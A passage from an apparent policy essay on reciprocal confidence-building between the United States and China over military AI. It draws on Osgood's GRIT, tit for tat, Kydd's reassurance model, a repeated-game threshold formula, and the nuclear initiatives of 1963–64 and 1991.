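Even if the law allowed an exchange, each state would want to see what its rival offered before giving anything, and if both wait, no exchange takes place. Theorists have proposed several solutions, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried versions of them in nuclear arms control, most famously in 1963 and 1991.

### Graduated reciprocation and tit for tat

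In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side simply begin, using a strategy called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state publicly announces a small conciliatory step, takes it, and invites its rival to respond in some way. If the rival responds, the state takes a slightly larger step. Matthew Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains that the step should be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the state taking it. The invitation should not demand anything specific, because a rival in a tense dispute would probably think the demand excessive.

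One of Osgood's six rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), is to keep making gestures for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing in return, since suspicious leaders may dismiss a single gesture as a trick. If the rival did something hostile, Osgood wanted the first state to respond firmly enough not to look weak but mildly enough that the gestures could resume. According to Bidgood, Osgood's 1980 version of the rules put much more emphasis on protecting the first state in case the other took advantage.

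A navy could apply this to military AI by announcing that its armed drones would stay 20 kilometres further from a rival's ships for three months. If the rival pulled back its own drones, or began giving notice of its exercises, the navy could extend the period. If the rival moved its ships into the gap, the drones would return to their earlier positions.

A state using tit for tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), is less patient. It cooperates once and then copies its rival's last move, so the navy would offer nothing further until the rival had done something similar. In *Arms Control without Treaties?* (1998), Bunn and Holloway compare both strategies with conditional reciprocity, in which a state says what it will do and exactly what it wants in return. Most of the successes in their review of American and Soviet moves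 since 1953 were conditional. They also believe that secret talks came before all the successful conditional moves made in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. A condition protects a leader from criticism at home, and talks make it less likely that the rival will ignore the offer.

Unconditional steps are easier to ignore. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. The main exception was Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut another 500,000 troops without asking for anything specific in return. Bunn and Holloway judge that this step had more important long-term results than any other they studied. But Soviet conservatives thought Gorbachev had received far too little for it, and many of them supported the coup attempt against him in August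 1991.

### What makes a step reassuring

A rival may take a friendly step only to put the other side off its guard. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) argues that trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A step is fully reassuring only if an untrustworthy state would not have taken it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's model, in which a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation and an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it.

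| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The two states meet twice, and the stakes may differ between the meetings. If the stakes of the first meeting are too low, an untrustworthy state will cooperate in order to cheat at the second, and if they are too high, a trustworthy state will not risk cooperating. With these payoffs, and a 1 in 3 chance that each state is trustworthy, a first step is fully reassuring if its stakes are between about 67 and 200 percent of the later ones. If the chance is only 1 in 10, they must be between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd found that a suitable first step always exists, but states are more likely to misjudge the stakes it requires when distrust is deep.

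Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them students, who played for money. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of the later ones, trustworthy players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. When the stakes were twice the later ones, they made nearly 85 percent, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of good intentions. But people cooperated much less than the model predicted. When players knew that only a third of their partners were likely to be trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Governments may behave differently, since they have more time to think than the students did and more to lose.

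For military AI, agreeing on the definition of an incident is a weak signal of good faith, because a state that planned to cheat would probably agree too. A stronger signal would be a promise to ground a type of drone for a month whenever one crossed a border and its owner blamed the software. This would be a nuisance for a state whose drones really did malfunction, but much worse for one that wanted to pass off deliberate probes as accidents.

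### When a repeated exchange can last

In a simple model, two rival states each give the other one safety item per round. The receiver gains b from each item. The giver loses c, for instance because the rival's forces become stronger, but gains s because the rival is now less likely to cause an accident that harms the giver. A state that both gives and receives has a net gain of b + s − c in each round.

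Each state values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, the round after that at δ², and so on. The fraction is lower if leaders are impatient or think the exchange may soon end. Continuing indefinitely is worth:

(b + s − c) / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats takes its rival's gift and gives nothing. It gains b once, and then the rival ends the exchange. If s is less than c, cooperation lasts when continuing is worth at least b, which simplifies to:

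δ ≥ (c − s) / b

If c is 2, b is 5 and s is 0, each state must give the next round a weight of at least 0.4. If s is 1, a weight of 0.2 is enough. So two fairly impatient governments might keep up an exchange if each benefits from the other's safety.

When s exceeds c, a state gains by giving even if its rival never reciprocates. If s were 3, each gift would bring the giver a net benefit of 1. The strongest advocates of sharing have this case in mind, because s is the earlier (p − q) × H and c is C. If help made the rival so bold that accidents became more common, s would be negative. If s were −1, the necessary weight would rise to 0.6.

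The formula also assumes that each state discovers cheating immediately, but a false incident report might take years to expose. If a cheater could collect three gifts before the other side noticed, the necessary weight would be the cube root of the original figure, rising from 0.4 to 0.74 when s is 0 and from 0.2 to 0.58 when s is 1. This is a good reason to begin with information that the other side can check quickly.

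Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that good behaviour in small matters does not guarantee good behaviour when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. In the formula, larger stakes alone make no difference, because doubling b, c and s leaves the threshold unchanged. The problem arises when c grows faster than b. A description of a recall receiver might have the values already used, which give a threshold of 0.2. If a list of a weapon's flaws had a c of 8, a b of 10 and an s of 1, the threshold would be 0.7.

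### Why a fixed stock of secrets can unravel

So far we have assumed that neither state knows which round will be the last. Suppose instead that each state has exactly five methods to trade, one a year, and that giving a method away hurts the giver more than it helps. In the fifth year neither state has any future gifts to lose, so both keep their last method secret. Both can foresee this, so withholding the fourth method carries no penalty either, and they keep that one secret too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so two states that follow it never trade anything.

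If rival states trade only written alignment methods, they may eventually run out, and the state due to send the last one could withhold it and lose nothing in return. They can avoid this by also trading incident reports. Armed forces will keep having near misses, and each retrained program may have new faults, so the reports could continue for as long as both sides use AI. A state that withheld the last method would then stop receiving the other side's reports.

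### The moves of 1963 and 1964

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as the Soviet Union did not. He also announced that test-ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Soviet government stopped jamming foreign radio so that its citizens could hear him, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. Five days later, *Clinton St. Quarterly* reports, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech. By 25 July they and Britain had agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'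 *John F. Kennedy’s Strategy of Peace Speech*.

The exchange continued after Kennedy's death. On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev both announced cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons. Khrushchev's cuts included stopping work on two large plutonium reactors. He had admitted beforehand, in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, that this was "not a disarmament measure" and suggested using the same method of "mutual example" to withdraw troops from Germany. Bunn and Holloway count the withdrawal of some 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops among the moves of this period. The exchange ended as Khrushchev lost power that October and the Vietnam War escalated.

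It is uncertain how much Osgood influenced this. Matthew Bunn writes that Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bidgood notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, though this does not show that Kennedy read it.

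The timing of Kennedy's step may have contributed more to the result than the step itself. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they had already discussed most of the bargain. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Soviet officials had earlier proposed a treaty covering the same three environments, together with a pause in underground tests. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally before the speech, and his offer was conditional. Similar pauses in testing had begun in 1958 and ended in 1961 after a dispute over Berlin, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts that moratorium as a failure.

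Critics also questioned what the treaty achieved, since both countries kept testing underground. The New York Review of Books called it the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion". The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in *Clinton St. Quarterly*, thought the thaw stalled partly because it had worked too well. The Soviets began offering their own initiatives, West Germany objected, and Washington feared losing control of the process.

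### The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and remove smaller nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads, store more than 1,000 others, and take its long-range bombers off alert. He suggested that Gorbachev respond but did not make it a condition. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to withdraw more than 10,000 similar weapons to central bases and took Soviet bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert. The initiatives removed perhaps 17,000 weapons from service, according to NTI, which calls them the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date. The promises were not legally binding, and neither side could verify that the other kept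 them.

This looks like a success for graduated reciprocation, but the circumstances were unusual. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments had reason to fear that Moscow would lose control of its weapons. Soviet forces had already started bringing some of them back from the outlying republics. The American weapons were mainly meant to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which was no longer likely. In the formula's terms, Bush gave up something of little value to him and got a very valuable response.

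Fuhrmann and Early put more weight on Bush himself in *Following START*. They conclude that prospect theory, a psychological account of when people accept risks, best explains the initiatives. If they are right, another president in the same position might have waited for a treaty.

### A possible order for military AI

Brundage and Werner point to an American-led declaration on responsible military AI as a shared standard, which the Pentagon could back with confidence-building measures. As that work progressed, the United States and China would have to agree on how to verify each other's commitments, perhaps using the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. The United States could also signal restraint by funding work that benefits everyone, such as fixing weaknesses in open-source software on a large scale. American computers run much of the same software, so s probably exceeds c here,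 and the United States would benefit even if China did not reciprocate. But a hostile government would also have reason to fix the software, so doing it reveals little about American intentions. A sequence therefore needs some steps that benefit the country taking them regardless of the response, and others risky enough to reassure its rival.

One possible order follows. The numbers are only illustrations.

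| Step | What each state does | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Defines terms such as "AI incident", then sorts 20 invented cases | Both sort at least 18 cases the same way and can explain the rest |
| Incident channel | Exchanges test messages, then real warnings | Quick acknowledgements continue during a dispute, and each state reports an incident that the other could observe |
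| Old near misses | Describes a failure that it has since corrected everywhere | The reply gives a cause that was not public and that engineers can look for in their own systems |
| Safety procedures | Explains how it tests one function, such as drone recall | Engineers can follow the explanation, and drones turn back in exercises that the other side can see |
| Demonstrations | Lets visitors choose which drones to recall | Each state gives the visitors a real choice and admits any failures |
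| Joint work on verification | Helps build a sealed test, first for a civilian model | Both accept an unwelcome result, and then try the test on a recall function |

The United States and China have started on the first two steps in the wrong order. They announced an incident channel before defining an incident, and the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. If the channel goes unused, neither side will know whether the other has had no incidents or defines them differently.

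Verification comes last in this order, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the safer areas for cooperation, because a joint test for weapons requires engineers from both sides to work together on a tool that both need to get right. If Ding is right about trust, they would do this better after several years of smaller exchanges. In the meantime, researchers could still study verification on open-weight civilian models.

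Neither state has to go first in the first two steps, because both can define terms and send test messages at the same time. In the third, one of them has to admit a mistake first. Washington could start with the chatbot error that nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. Much of the story is already public, so an official account could do little harm to security if it left out the intelligence sources. It would also be embarrassing enough for Beijing to take it somewhat seriously. American officials could first ask privately whether Beijing would answer with a case of its own.

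If no answer came, the United States could offer one more old case of the same size and then wait. If a reply is late or vague, a state should ask about it privately before concluding that the other side is cheating, since a military bureaucracy may need months to approve a single paragraph. It should not take a larger step just to keep the process going.

### Unequal partners

The same step can affect two rivals very differently. In 1960 Eisenhower decided to propose that both superpowers stop making nuclear material for weapons. The United States was far ahead, and he argued that a halt would preserve its lead and that inspections would give it broad access to Soviet territory. The Soviet Union refused to accept a halt until it had caught up. Its ambassador, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked why it should stop when the Americans had been producing for five years longer, according to the National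 Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010).

In AI, the stronger side may be the reluctant one, because it has less to learn. If it lost 2 units of value by sharing a method, gained 1 in safety, and got back something worth only 1 in the next round, it would have to give that round a weight of (2 − 1)/1, or 1, to break even. That means valuing the next round as much as the present one, and no government values the future that highly. If the weaker side could add something worth another 2, the required weight would fall to (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

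The extra contribution can be of a different kind. Osgood allowed for this, and Gorbachev's 1991 announcement covered many more weapons than Bush's. A state that did not want to reveal its drones' error rates could instead give advance notice of its drone exercises. The stronger side could also go first more often, as long as it did not use the weaker side's responses to look for targets.

### Knowledge that cannot be taken back

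Bush could have sent the weapons back to their bases if Gorbachev had not responded in 1991, but a state that explains a testing method cannot make its rival forget it. Ending the exchange only stops future disclosures, so c has to include all the harm that a disclosure might do over its lifetime. If a method would strengthen the rival by 0.2 a year for ten years, c is 2 before discounting, even if the harm seems small at first.

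Osgood's advice to continue even when the rival does not respond therefore suits reversible steps better than sharing knowledge. A navy can keep its drones further away for another three months and then change its mind. It should be much slower to explain a second method if it has received nothing for the first. Before sharing knowledge, a state can usefully ask whether it would regret doing so if the exchange ended the next day.

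States can also share information that will soon be out of date, such as the results of recall tests on a type of drone the military is about to retire. They can divide a written method into parts and trade the parts one at a time, although a good engineer may be able to guess the rest from one part.

### After a spy scandal

Even if both states keep their promises, a scandal could end the exchange, as the Cox report ended the one between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. This risk makes cheating more tempting from the start. If leaders would otherwise give the next round a weight of 0.9, a 30 percent chance that a scandal ends the exchange first lowers that weight to 0.63. That is still above the basic thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2, but below the 0.74 needed when s is 0 and a cheater can collect three gifts unnoticed.

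The two governments will keep spying on each other whatever they agree. They could decide beforehand that ordinary espionage does not end the exchange, but that using a joint meeting to steal secrets suspends meetings of that kind. They would also need to settle which countries' actions can justify suspending or ending the exchange. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, it cited France's tests as a justification, although France had never joined the moratorium.

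After a scandal, demonstrations and engineers' visits would probably have to stop first, because they offer the best opportunities for spying. Written reports of old near misses could continue. The incident channel should stay open in any case, since it reveals little and an accidental shot is most likely to start a war when the governments are angry with each other.
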